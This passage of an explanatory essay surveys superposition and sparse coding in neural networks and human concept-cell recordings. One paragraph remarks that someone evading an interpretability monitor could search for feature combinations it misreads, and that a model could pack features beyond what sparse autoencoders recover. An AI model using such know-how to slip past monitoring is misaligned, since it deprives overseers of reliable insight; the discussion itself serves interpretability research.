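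The need to save energy may also affect whether single neurons have meanings. Elhage and colleagues point out that neuroscientists often suppose this need pushes brains towards sparse codes in which features line up with neurons. It would do so if a neuron's energy use rises in proportion to its firing rate, or more slowly. A feature whose direction has length 1 needs a total activity of 1 if it lies along one neuron, but a total of 10 if it is spread evenly over 100 neurons, because each neuron needs an activity of 0.1.

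Later researchers showed how networks could learn sparse codes. In 1990 Peter Földiák described a network in which units that were often active together came to inhibit each other, while each unit adjusted its threshold so that it was rarely active. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field expressed the goal as a quantity to minimize:

error = Σ over pixels (image − Σ *aᵢφᵢ*)² + *λ* Σ *S*(*aᵢ*)

Each *φᵢ* is a small pattern of light and dark, and *aᵢ* is how much of it goes into the reconstructed image. The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalizes activity through a function *S*, such as the absolute value, and *λ* sets the weight of this penalty. When Olshausen and Field applied this to photographs of nature, they got mostly short edges at different angles, like those that drive cells in the first visual area of the cortex. The sparse autoencoders that researchers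 now apply to language models have an objective of the same general form.

The fly's mushroom body, a brain region that helps it learn about odours, is a biological example of this compromise. It has about 2,000 Kenyon cells. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* explains that a code with one cell per odour could represent only 2,000 odours, and the fly would miss an odour whenever that cell failed to respond. Overlap between responses helps flies recognize the same odour on different occasions and generalize between similar mixtures, but too much overlap makes odours hard to tell apart. The review therefore suggests that a sparse but not extremely sparse code may be a good balance. It cites a computational study in which responses varied more from trial to trial when fewer than 10 percent of the cells responded.

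Codes near the localist end may also help memories last. *Grandmother Cells and Distributed Representations* suggests that a very selective neuron may become almost silent when its preferred stimulus is absent, which could preserve a visual memory for decades without reactivation. This is a hypothesis, not a measured result.

### Units that respond to combinations

So far, the units in a pattern have had no particular meaning. Often they do, and then it matters whether each unit represents one property or a combination of several. Elhage and colleagues use the example of four shapes in four colours. A network could represent the 16 coloured shapes with 16 units, one for each, or with eight units, four for shape and four for colour. It could also number the coloured shapes in binary, using four units.

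The eight-unit code is easy to read, and it generalizes well because anything the network learns about red applies to every red shape. But no choice of weights can make an output unit respond to red triangles and blue squares but not to red squares or blue triangles. The total input for each pair is the same, red + triangle + blue + square, so the first two items cannot both be above a threshold while the other two are both below it.

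Adding a unit that is active only for red triangles solves the problem. The output starts at 1, drops by 1 for red and by 1 for triangle, and rises by 2 when the new unit is active. It is then 1 for red triangles and blue squares, and 0 for red squares and blue triangles. There are 16 ways to sort these four items into yes and no. A linear readout can produce 14 of them from the separate colour and shape units, and all 16 with the extra unit.

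In neuroscience, a unit has mixed selectivity if its response depends on several properties, and this selectivity is nonlinear if the response is more than a sum of separate effects. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) argue that units with nonlinear mixed selectivity make a population's activity high-dimensional, meaning that it varies in many independent ways, so a simple linear readout can produce a huge number of different responses. Highly specialized neurons give low-dimensional activity, which prevents a linear readout from producing several responses that depend on more than one property.

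This is a strong argument against a code that only has separate units for each property. It is weaker against localist codes in general, because the unit for red triangles is localist relative to red triangles, and the 16-unit code would let a linear readout solve every possible task. But the number of units such a code needs grows quickly with the number of properties. Ten yes-or-no properties would require 1,024 units, one for each combination, while units that mix properties at random can support many of the same tasks with fewer units.

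*Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* compares two simulated populations. The one with random mixed selectivity made it easy to tell combinations apart but generalized poorly. The other, which had a structured code with minimal selectivity, generalized well but made combinations harder to tell apart. The better code therefore depends on whether the task requires distinguishing combinations or applying existing knowledge to new ones.

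*Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that mixed codes are also more reliable and efficient, even without a linear readout. If so, brains should mix properties even when no task requires it. Recordings reported in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* fit this broad prediction. Neurons fell into distinct categories by response in only a few regions, all in the primary sensory areas. In every region, patterns of activity scored close to the maximum on a measure of how freely a linear readout could separate them.

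### Fitting more directions than units

Language models often represent features as directions. A layer of *n* units can hold only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold many more if they overlap slightly, as in superposition.

To see this, build each direction by giving every unit a value of +1/√*n* or −1/√*n* at random. Measure the overlap of two directions by multiplying them unit by unit and adding up the products. The result is zero on average and typically about 1/√*n* in size. By a standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that it exceeds some tolerance *ε* is at most 2e^(−*nε*²/2). Since *M* directions form fewer than *M*²/2 pairs, the expected number of pairs that overlap too much is less than *M*²e^(−*nε*²/2). If this is no more than one, at least one choice of directions has no such pairs. That holds for any number of directions up to

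*M* = e^(*nε*²/4)

With a tolerance of 0.2, this guarantees about 22,000 directions for 1,000 units and about 2 × 10¹⁷ for 4,000. For 100 units it guarantees fewer than three, so small examples can give a poor idea of what large networks can do.

A later unit can estimate how active a feature is by measuring the overlap between the layer's state and that feature's direction. The estimate is the right value plus some interference from each of the other active features. If *k* others are active at a strength of 1, the interference is typically about √(*k*/*n*). In a layer of 1,000 units, this is 0.1 with ten active features and 0.5, halfway between off and on, with 250. A layer may therefore store a vast number of features, but only a few can be active together, which is why superposition depends on sparsity.

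Such a code also degrades gracefully. If a tenth of the 1,000 units fail, each feature's signal falls from 1 to 0.9, and the interference from ten other features falls from 0.1 to about 0.095. No feature is lost, but the ratio of signal to interference falls by about 5 percent for every feature.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an even simpler case, with two features stored in a single number. The number is the first feature minus the second, so +1 means the first is active and −1 means the second is. A network can read the first feature with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and the second by reversing the sign before applying the ReLU. This fails when both features are active at once, because they cancel and the layer appears to contain neither.

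Suppose each feature is active independently 1 percent of the time. A unit that stores only the first feature misses the second whenever it occurs, for an average squared error of 0.01. A unit that stores both makes two errors when they occur together, one time in 10,000, for an average squared error of 0.0002. Storing both in one unit, called superposition, gives the lower error whenever each feature is active less than half the time.

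Without the nonlinear function, even the best linear readout accounts for only half the variation in each feature, however rare the features are. Shi and colleagues observe that a poor result from a linear probe (a linear readout trained to detect a feature) therefore doesn't show that the feature is missing.

### The toy model of 2022

These calculations show that superposition can work, but not that training will produce it. Elhage and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested this with very small networks. Each network compressed a list of feature values **x** into a shorter list **h** and then tried to recover the original:

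**h** = *W***x**

**x**′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ**h** + **b**)

Each column of the weight matrix *W* is the direction of one feature. The network uses the same directions for storing features and for reading them, and the constants **b** can suppress small amounts of interference. Training minimized the squared error, weighted by the importance *I* of each feature:

*L* = Σ over inputs Σ over features *Iᵢ* (*xᵢ* − *xᵢ*′)²

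Each feature was zero with probability *S*, its sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The researchers trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, it stored the two most important at right angles and left out the other three. At 80 percent sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five as a pentagon.

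The researchers explained this as a balance between two forces. For a version of the network without the ReLU, the loss is approximately

*L* ~ Σ *Iᵢ* (1 − ‖*Wᵢ*‖²)² + Σ over pairs *Iⱼ* (*Wⱼ* · *Wᵢ*)²

where *Wᵢ* is the direction of feature *i*. The first term falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. Without the ReLU, it is never worth storing more features than there are dimensions. With it, negative interference costs nothing when only one feature is active, so storing extra features pays off if they are sparse enough.

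The networks often switched abruptly from ignoring a feature to storing it in superposition, or from superposition to giving it a whole dimension, like a phase change in physics. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the average feature used either one dimension or half a dimension over wide ranges of sparsity. Features that use half a dimension are stored in pairs that point in opposite directions. The networks tended to store features at right angles if they occurred together, and in opposite directions if they never did.

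The toy model directly demonstrated that training can produce superposition, but it used invented features that the researchers already knew. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in real networks too, but were much less sure that the geometry would be the same. Researchers at Redwood Research repeated the experiments and found that the boundaries looked quite different with other nonlinear functions.

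The result also doesn't explain every polysemantic neuron, so finding one doesn't prove that a network has run short of space. Shi and colleagues show that two features at right angles to each other can make two neurons polysemantic if the features' directions lie at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Those features are not in superposition, because they don't overlap, and rotating the axes would separate them perfectly. The survey also describes work by Lecomte and colleagues, who found that random starting weights can make neurons polysemantic even when the layer has room for every feature.

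*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) looked for signs of superposition in full-sized language models. The researchers adapted the toy model and varied the amount of superposition. With little superposition, the network stored only the most common features, and how quickly the error fell with width depended on how common the remaining features were. With strong superposition, the network stored all the features with some overlap, and the error was inversely proportional to the width for many distributions of feature frequency. This is because the squared overlap of random directions is about 1/*n*, where *n* is the width, so doubling the width halves the squared overlap.

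Four families of open language models followed nearly the same rule, with loss inversely proportional to width raised to the power 0.91. This supports the theory, but Liu and colleagues treated each token as one feature and examined the models' output layers. Shi and colleagues note that such a match does not show what drives the loss in the rest of the network.

### How many features can a later layer read?

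*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates the number of nearly perpendicular directions from the number of features a model can use. Early discussions often inferred the second from the first. A layer represents features linearly if its state is a sum of feature directions. The features are linearly accessible only if a fixed linear readout can also recover each one. This requires the direction that reads a feature to be nearly perpendicular to the directions that store the other features, though the storing directions may overlap a great deal with one another.

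How wide a layer must be depends on whether it has to handle the worst combination of active features or only a typical one. Suppose a layer of width *n* has at most *k* features active at once, and the overlaps between features are about 1/√*n*. In the worst combination, *k* overlaps all have the same sign and add up to an error of about *k*/√*n*, so *n* must grow in proportion to *k*² to keep the error fixed. In a typical combination, positive and negative overlaps partly cancel and the error is about √(*k*/*n*), so *n* only needs to grow in proportion to *k*.

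Garg and colleagues proved that no arrangement of directions can avoid nearly quadratic growth if a linear readout has to work for every combination. Adding a bias and a nonlinear function to the readout doesn't help much. Vompa (2026) proved in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* that linear growth is enough if the directions are random and the readout only has to work with high probability for any given combination.

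| How the features are read | What must work | Width, up to constant factors |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse optimization, a nonlinear search for the few active features | Every combination | *k* log(*m*/*k*) is enough |
| One fixed linear readout | Every combination | At least (*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*); *k*² log *m* is enough |
| One fixed linear readout, random directions | Any given combination, with high probability | *k* log *m* is enough |

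With a million features, ten active at once, and an allowed error of up to 0.5 in each, random directions should overlap by no more than 0.05 to be safe for every combination. By the earlier formula, this requires about 22,100 units. By Vompa's formula, about 1,530 are enough with no noise and a 1 percent chance of failure. Noise raises this number because it uses up the same margin for error as interference.

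Vompa argues that networks normally operate in the typical case. That is plausible for ordinary text, although real features are correlated and their directions aren't random. The worst case would matter more for monitoring, since someone trying to evade a monitor could search for combinations of features that it misreads. Vompa also points out that standard sparse autoencoders read features in effectively a single linear step, while transformers can in principle decode them iteratively and nonlinearly. A model could therefore pack features more densely than a sparse autoencoder can recover.

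All these formulas allow the number of features to grow exponentially with width, but only if the number active at once stays fixed. Elhage and colleagues noted that if each feature instead has a fixed chance *p* of being active, adding features also increases the number active at once. The number of features can then grow only in proportion to the width, at roughly 1/(*p* log(1/*p*)) features per dimension. Up to a constant factor, this is about 4 features per dimension when each is active 10 percent of the time, and about 145 when each is active 0.1 percent of the time. How much superposition helps a real model depends on how rarely its features are active, which nobody can measure without first deciding what the features are.

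### Storing features and computing with them

Networks can use shared neurons both to store features and to compute new ones from them. In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 neurons to calculate the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were dense, each neuron served a single feature. As the features became sparser, more neurons became polysemantic, and in the sparsest case all of them were.

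But computing features requires a wider network than storing them. Shi and colleagues describe a proof by Adler and Shavit about networks that must compute whether particular pairs of features are both active. Storing the answers for *d* pairs requires a width that grows only with log *d*, if few are active at once. A network design that can compute any chosen list of *d* answers needs a width of at least about √(*d* log *d*), given a fixed number of layers and a fixed precision for each weight. A layer of width *n* can therefore store exponentially many features, but such a design can compute only about *n*²/log *n* new ones. A network specialized for one list may need less width.

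It is harder to establish whether training finds such solutions. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to 100 features, and it did better than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the other 50. Bhagat and colleagues later traced this advantage to an unintended mixing of the features in the task. The advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing.

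Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained a network on the corrected task and found that the training objective determined whether features shared neurons. With the usual squared error, the network again handled half the features and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, it handled all of them with a sparse distributed code. Each feature used five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features.

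The value of superposition also depends on which resource is limited. When the number of neurons is limited, superposition is attractive because it makes a small network behave somewhat like a larger one. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that if only active neurons used compute, a polysemantic neuron could be split into several dedicated ones without using more compute, since only the relevant one would be active at a time. Their preliminary comparisons suggested that superposition would not be the best choice in that case, although it came close for very sparse features.

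An ordinary transformer computes every MLP neuron for every token, including the inactive ones. Mixture-of-experts models divide their neurons into blocks and run only a few blocks for each token, which avoids some of that computation. Elhage and colleagues therefore expected these models to have less superposition.

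## What have recordings from single human neurons shown?

Calculations can't establish which codes brains use, so neuroscientists record the spikes that single neurons fire. In people, they can do this only during certain medical treatments. When drugs cannot control a patient's epileptic seizures, surgeons may be able to help by removing the tissue where the seizures begin. To find that tissue, they implant thin electrodes deep in the brain for a week or more. Microwires at the tips of the electrodes can record single neurons, so researchers show the patients pictures or play them stories during that time. Medical need determines where the electrodes go, and most recordings come from the medial temporal lobe, a region on the inner side of each half of the brain that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala and is important for memory.

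A microwire detects spikes from several neighbouring neurons at once. Software sorts the spikes by shape, but it can't always separate neighbouring neurons, so some of the resulting signals combine spikes from several neurons. Published counts of neurons often include these mixed signals.

### The discovery of concept cells

In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) looked for neurons in eight patients that respond to a particular person or thing however it is shown. They first showed each patient about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects, some chosen after interviewing the patient. In a later session, they showed three to eight different views of each person or thing that had made at least one neuron respond. Every picture appeared six times, for one second each time. A neuron counted as responding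 if it fired at least two spikes between 0.3 and 1 second after the picture appeared and exceeded its resting average by five standard deviations.

Of 993 recorded signals, 132 responded to at least one picture, and those responded to 2.8 percent of the pictures on average. Quian Quiroga and colleagues then scored how well each signal separated the pictures of one person or thing from all the others, with 1 meaning perfect separation and 0.5 meaning chance. Fifty-one of the 132 scored higher for one person or thing than for any of 99 random groups of pictures, and the median score of those 51 was 0.94.

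The best-known of these neurons fired about five spikes for each of seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, and was almost silent for nearly everything else, including pictures of her with Brad Pitt. A neuron in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, to a drawing of her, to her dressed as Catwoman and to her written name, but not to other people dressed as Catwoman. A third signal responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The buildings look alike, and the patient thought both were the Opera House. However, only eight of the 132 signals responded to someone or something and also to the matching name.

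Researchers now call such neurons concept cells. Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim to have found grandmother cells, because eight of the 51 signals responded to two different people or things. They also noted that the patients saw only a tiny sample of what they could recognize, so finding a cell's one preferred thing among so few pictures would be a remarkable coincidence. The Aniston neuron later turned out to respond also to Lisa Kudrow, who starred in the same television series.

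### How many things does one cell respond to?

No experiment can test a neuron on every object a patient knows. If a patient knows 20,000 objects, showing each one six times, for a second each time, would take 33 hours, and a typical session lasts about half an hour. A neuron that responds to one picture in 100 may therefore be much less selective than it looks. If every degree of selectivity were equally likely before the test, there would be a 95 percent chance that this neuron responds to less than 4.6 percent of all objects, so it could still respond to about 900 of the 20,000.

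Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), got a better estimate by pooling 1,425 signals from 34 sessions. They assumed that each neuron either responds or doesn't, that neurons respond independently, and that all neurons respond to the same share of things, *a*. The chance that a neuron responds to *r* out of *S* pictures is then

C(*S*, *r*) *aʳ* (1 − *a*)^(*S* − *r*)

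For each session, Waydo and colleagues calculated the probability of each value of *a* from the number of neurons that responded and the number of pictures that produced a response. Averaged over the sessions, the most probable value was 0.23 percent and the mean was 0.54 percent. With a looser definition of a response, these rose to 0.70 and 1.2 percent. They concluded that *a* most likely lies between 0.2 and 1 percent.

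The same number is also the average share of neurons that respond to any one thing. The medial temporal lobes contain about a billion neurons, and by one estimate an adult recognizes 10,000 to 30,000 objects. Multiplying these numbers by *a* gives the following figures.

| Share *a* | Neurons that respond to each object | Objects that each neuron responds to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23% | 2.3 million | 23–69 |
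| 0.54% | 5.4 million | 54–162 |
| 1% | 10 million | 100–300 |

Writers often combine two figures that come from different values of *a*. The estimate of 2 million neurons per object is based on the most probable value, and the estimate of 50 to 150 objects per neuron is based on the mean.

On either figure, this code is sparse but far from one cell per object. Plaut and McClelland cited the estimate as evidence against the localist view. They added that most neurons elsewhere in the brain probably help represent hundreds of objects, since the hippocampus is thought to have unusually sparse codes. In 2009, Bowers had suggested instead that the 50 to 150 things a neuron responds to might all be the same person. Plaut and McClelland replied that *a* is a share of distinct things. If each neuron stood for only one thing and *a* were 0.2 percent, there could be only 1/0.002 = 500 things, far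 fewer than people can recognize.

This refutes Bowers's reading if the cells represent everything a person knows. But Waydo and colleagues had mentioned that the cells might instead signal how recent or familiar something is. Such a memory system might track only a few hundred things at a time, and each cell might respond to just one or a few of them. A total of 500 would then be plausible, but the patient would not rely on these cells to recognize a face.

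The assumption that all neurons are equally selective is also doubtful. With *a* at 0.54 percent, the model predicts that 15.9 neurons in a typical session will respond to a total of 17.9 pictures. Waydo and colleagues found 7.9 neurons responding to 16.4 pictures. They considered the overall agreement very good, but half as many neurons as predicted responded to nearly as many pictures, which suggests that some neurons respond much more readily than others.

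Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, tested this on later recordings in which patients saw about 97 things. A single value of *a* for all neurons fitted extremely badly. A model with two groups of neurons fitted the hippocampal data well. In it, 7 percent of neurons each respond to 2.6 percent of things and the other 93 percent each respond to only 0.1 percent, so the average describes neither group. By these figures, about 85 percent of the neurons that respond to exactly one of the 97 things belong to the larger group.

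Magyar and Collins related a neuron's selectivity to the number of concepts it serves:

share of things it responds to = (concepts active at once × concepts per neuron) / total concepts

They put the total at a million, counting individual memories as concepts, and the share for the majority at 0.06 percent, so the product in the brackets is 600. They concluded that even this small share is much too large for a strictly local code in which only one concept is active at a time. But the product depends heavily on the total. With 20,000 concepts, it is 12. If electrodes also miss nine in ten neurons because those neurons never fire during the session, as some anatomical estimates suggest, it falls to about 1.

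In an earlier paper, *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* (2007), Collins and Jin reached a conclusion more favourable to localists. They argued from the 2005 data that fewer than 5 percent of the detected cells had a distributed code and that the rest could be grandmother cells for 100,000 or more categories. Their argument requires a very large number of undetected neurons, but those neurons might be silent because they do something else. The recordings rule out a dense code for these responses, but each neuron could plausibly respond to anywhere from one to several hundred things.

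### Does a concept cell respond to the person or the occasion?

A neuron that seems to represent Jennifer Aniston might instead represent the memory of an episode in which she appeared. Magyar and Collins raised this possibility to explain why one such neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow. One way to test it is to put the same person into different stories.

Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, did this with nine patients. In each session, they chose two people or places that had already made a neuron respond, and wrote two short stories about each. In one story, the narrator meets Jackie Chan at the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas and gets a compliment on a colourful shirt. The other story about Chan had a different time, place and ending. The patients learned and retold the four stories 10 to 15 times.

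Of 737 recorded signals, 33 responded differently to the two people or places while the patients were learning the stories. Only one of the 33 also responded differently to the two stories about its preferred person. Rey and colleagues recorded 22 of the 33 again during retelling. Of these, 16 still responded differently to the two people, and none responded differently to the two stories. They also trained a decoder on all the recorded neurons together. It identified the person 84 percent of the time and the story 46 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent for each. These results were surprising because neurons in the hippocampus of rats and monkeys often change their responses with the surroundings.

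If concept cells ignore context, something else has to record it. In *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) asked 16 patients to compare pairs of pictures according to a question that changed from trial to trial. Of 3,109 neurons, 597 responded to particular pictures and 200 to particular questions, and the two groups were largely separate. Only 50 neurons responded to a specific combination of picture and question. After the patients had practised, firing of picture neurons in the entorhinal cortex, which sends signals to the hippocampus, predicted firing of question neurons in the hippocampus tens of milliseconds later. This suggests that the brain can store a combination by linking picture neurons to question neurons, without a separate neuron for each one.

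The few neurons that represent combinations may still be important. *On the origin of memory neurons in the human hippocampus* (2025) proposes that neurons first represent whole episodes and gradually become concept cells as episodes that share an element overlap. On this view, a neuron's selectivity would depend on when researchers tested it.

Concept cells keep their preferences for at least a day. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, tracked 1,415 signals overnight in 17 patients who had learned a picture story. The neurons already preferred particular people or things before the patients learned the story. They became active together again during deep sleep, but not in the order of the story. Of the 339 signals that responded to any picture, the researchers set aside 25 that responded to more than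 one. Eighty-six of the remaining 314 also responded to the matching written name, and the researchers classed these as concept cells.

Niediek and colleagues note that any of the unresponsive neurons might have been a concept cell if the patient had seen a picture of the right thing. By the same reasoning, any of the 86 might have responded to a second thing that was not pictured. Their definition guarantees that every concept cell in the study responded to exactly one picture, so those single responses are not evidence that concept cells stand for only one thing.

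### All or nothing, or a matter of degree

A concept cell that responds to Jennifer Aniston might respond to nobody else, or it might also respond slightly to other actors. Karkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Tuning of Single Neurons in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, built a system that analysed spikes as they occurred. When a neuron responded to a picture, the system chose further pictures with similar or less similar meanings. Responses weakened gradually as pictures became less similar in meaning to the neuron's preferred one, most steeply in the hippocampus. Measures that treat meaning as continuous also described the whole population's activity better than measures that sort pictures into categories.

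Graded responses show that these cells aren't simple on-off switches, but they don't rule out a localist code, because Page's definition allows weaker responses to similar things. They also make a cell's measured selectivity depend on the threshold for counting a response, which is one reason Waydo and colleagues got a higher value of *a* with a looser definition of a response.

Some cells respond to several things that a person connects through experience or knowledge. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) describes a neuron that responded to photographs and the written name of the actor Mr. T, and also to Dolph Lundgren, but not to Sylvester Stallone. All three acted in *Rocky* films, so neither general similarity nor the film series explains why the neuron responded to only two of them. In other experiments, some neurons that responded to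 one person or place started responding to another soon after the patient learned to associate the two. A cell that responds to two things may therefore represent a link between them or belong to two overlapping groups of cells.

Patterns of activity across many neurons contain information that single cells don't show. Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, recorded 4,917 signals while 25 patients looked at ten pictures from each of ten categories. A classifier trained on the activity could identify the category of pictures it had not been trained on. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (2025) likewise reports that groups of hippocampal neurons represent five picture categories in a distributed way. Experiments with speech have also found evidence of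 distributed coding in this region.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated words

The strongest challenge to concept cells as a general account comes from recordings of people listening to stories. Franch and colleagues (2026) reported that hippocampal neurons represent the meanings of spoken words, and that words with similar meanings produce similar patterns of activity. Yan and Hayden (2026), in *Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons*, describe a further study by the same group, which recorded 498 hippocampal neurons in 15 patients as they listened to six podcast stories (7,346 words in 47 minutes).

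The researchers analysed only nouns. They described each noun by 100 numbers taken from the language model GPT-2's internal representation of it, then fitted a weighted sum of these numbers to each neuron's firing. They used the fitted weights to predict the neuron's response to 50,000 nouns, most of which the patient had not heard during the experiment. The predicted responses peaked around several separate kinds of meaning. Yan and Hayden call the neurons polysemantic, a term borrowed from AI research.

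For comparison, the researchers ran the same analysis on simulated populations of concept cells at ten levels of selectivity between 0.2 and 1 percent, the range that Waydo and colleagues had proposed. Each real neuron spread its firing over many more words than the simulated cells did and conveyed more information per word. The similarities between the real firing patterns also matched the similarities between meanings in GPT-2, and the match improved as the researchers included more neurons. The simulated populations showed almost no match at any level of selectivity, and adding cells did not steadily improve it.

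This comparison is less decisive than it seems, because the simulation assumes that neurons are either on or off and respond independently. Under those assumptions, "cat" and "dog" should share no more active cells than "cat" and "car", so the lack of a match is almost guaranteed. Karkowski and colleagues found that real concept cells respond in a graded way.

The localist units in Page's simulated face network also gave graded responses, and recording more of them made it possible to tell more faces apart. The same improvement in recordings from real neurons therefore does not show that the code is distributed.

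Another of Yan and Hayden's results is harder for localists to explain. A graded localist neuron should respond most to words close in meaning to its own concept, so those words should also be close in meaning to one another. The researchers extracted 13 recurring patterns of response from the population and compared the words that scored highest on each. These words were closer in meaning than randomly chosen words for only one pattern, about as far apart as random words for eight, and further apart for four. Noise in the recordings could make the highest-scoring words look random, but it would not normally make them further apart than random words. The researchers also found individual neurons that responded most to nouns unusually far apart in meaning.

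Even so, the distance between words in a language model may not reflect how closely one person's memory connects them. Someone who once lost a dog in Lisbon may connect "dog" and "Lisbon", which are far apart in GPT-2, and a neuron for that memory would look polysemantic. Such associations could explain some of the scatter, but they give no obvious reason for the words a neuron responds to most to be further apart than random ones.

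The group also studied four people who speak English and Spanish. According to Baylor College of Medicine's *Scientists discover how the brain represents meaning across different languages* (2026), most neurons responded differently in the two languages, but the pattern of similarities between meanings stayed much the same. A few neurons responded similarly to translations such as "earth" and "tierra", as expected of concept cells. The shared pattern remained when the researchers excluded these neurons.

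### Are the two kinds of experiment comparable?

Yan and Hayden don't think their results refute concept cells. They suggest that dedicated neurons suit isolated pictures, while polysemantic ones suit natural speech, which involves thousands of concepts in quick succession. They may be right, but the experiments also differ in ways that could make the same neurons look dedicated in one and polysemantic in the other.

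One difference between the picture studies and the podcast study is how researchers chose the stimuli. Picture studies start with things that a patient is likely to know well, then select those that have already made a neuron respond strongly. The podcast study used whatever nouns came up. The podcast would probably never mention a patient's sister, so if a neuron responded mainly to her, the analysis would describe only its weak responses to other words.

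In the podcasts, spikes that belong to one word could easily count towards another. Concept cells start to respond about 0.3 seconds after a picture appears, and Quian Quiroga and colleagues counted spikes until the one-second mark. A new word in the podcasts began every 0.38 seconds on average, so two more words would have started by then. Each picture also appeared at least six times, whereas many words in a story occur only once or twice.

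The two kinds of study also measure selectivity differently. Picture studies count responses above a high threshold, while Yan and Hayden used measures that include all variation in firing. Magyar and Collins had shown in 2014 how misleading this difference can be. A common index of sparseness is

1 − (mean firing rate)² / (mean of the squared firing rates)

The index is close to 1 for a neuron that fires for a single word and 0 for one that fires equally for all words. Suppose a neuron fires ten spikes a second for one word out of a thousand, and averages one spike a second for the others, with a standard deviation of 0.7. By the threshold method, it responds to 0.1 percent of words and looks like an excellent concept cell. But it scores only about 0.36 on the index, because small differences among the other 999 words dominate the calculation. The average score in the podcast study was 0.37,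 so those neurons could have been concept cells, though the score doesn't show that they were.

The disagreement about context is harder to attribute to method. Yan and Hayden report that, in all 15 patients, neurons' preferences differed more between stories than within one story. Rey and colleagues also used stories but found almost no effect of context, even though they checked the neurons that had not responded to the chosen people as well as those that had. However, their stories were short, contained only a few elements and were repeated at least ten times. To resolve the disagreement, researchers would have to use pictures to identify concept cells, then record the same cells while the patient listens to long, natural stories that repeatedly mention each cell's preferred person.

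### Familiar and unfamiliar faces

A similar dispute over what counts as a fair test followed a study of macaque monkeys by Chang and Tsao in 2017. They recorded from face patches, areas of the visual cortex whose neurons respond mainly to faces, and described every face by its position in a space of 50 dimensions. Each dimension captured some aspect of shape or appearance. A cell's response was roughly a weighted sum:

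response ≈ baseline + *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*₅₀*f*₅₀

The *f*s are the face's coordinates, and the *w*s are the cell's weights, which define a direction, or axis, in the space. The cell's response depends on how far along this axis the face lies. Chang and Tsao report that even very different faces get the same response if they lie equally far along it, in a summary reproduced by Bownds (2017) in *Cracking the brain's code for facial identity*. From the responses of about 200 cells, they could reconstruct the face that a monkey was seeing.

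This code represents each face across many cells, but each cell has a simple meaning because it responds to the face's position along one axis. Chang and Tsao took this as evidence against the idea that single face cells encode individual people. The Simons Foundation's *Face Recognition Relies on Surprisingly Simple Code* (2017) added that grandmother cells probably do exist elsewhere in the brain, citing the 2005 recordings.

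Bowers replied that the experiment was irrelevant to the hypothesis because the monkeys saw unfamiliar human faces, and no localist theory predicts that a brain will have neurons for people it has never encountered. Tsao had argued in an interview that a brain could not have enough cells for all six billion people on Earth, but a brain needs cells only for the people it knows. Bowers, Martin and Gale (2019), in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*, extended this criticism to most of the evidence against grandmother cells.

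The objection is fair, because an axis code is useful for describing any face, including a new one, and a localist network could have such a code in the layer below its units for familiar people. But the objection shows only that this experiment doesn't rule out the hypothesis, and it provides no evidence that the hypothesis is true. The obvious next step is to repeat the recordings with faces that the monkeys know well and look for cells that respond to one of those faces more than its position on the axis would predict.

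Rossion and Taubert (2017), in *Commentary: The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, also disputed that Chang and Tsao had worked out the code for recognizing faces. As Bowers summarizes their argument, a linear decoder may succeed with neurons that the brain doesn't use for the task. The same caution applies to every study that decodes people, categories or word meanings from recorded neurons.

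### Recordings and the merits of a code

The strict grandmother cell hypothesis requires that recognition depend on the cell, and the best human evidence on this comes from brain damage. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe the patient H.M., whose surgeons removed much of the medial temporal lobe on both sides to treat epilepsy. H.M. could no longer form new memories of events, but did about as well as other people on tests of perception and general knowledge. Later researchers attributed some subtle deficits to damage outside the region. If people can recognize things without most of this tissue, the concept cells in it are probably not grandmother cells. Grandmother cells could still exist in the neocortex, for example in the anterior temporal lobe, which seems to be essential for general knowledge and where researchers have recorded few single neurons.

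Arruda and Quian Quiroga propose that the hippocampus uses sparse codes because it has to link arbitrary elements of an event, such as a friend and a café, while the neocortex uses distributed codes because general knowledge is hierarchical. Their proposal fits the theory that overlapping codes help with systematic tasks but cause interference in arbitrary ones. But the recordings don't test this explanation, since nobody has compared how well the same brain remembers when it uses a different code.

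Yan and Hayden argue that polysemantic neurons support the idea that the brain uses superposition to represent more features than it has dimensions. The recordings alone don't establish superposition, since neurons can be polysemantic even when there are enough dimensions for every feature.

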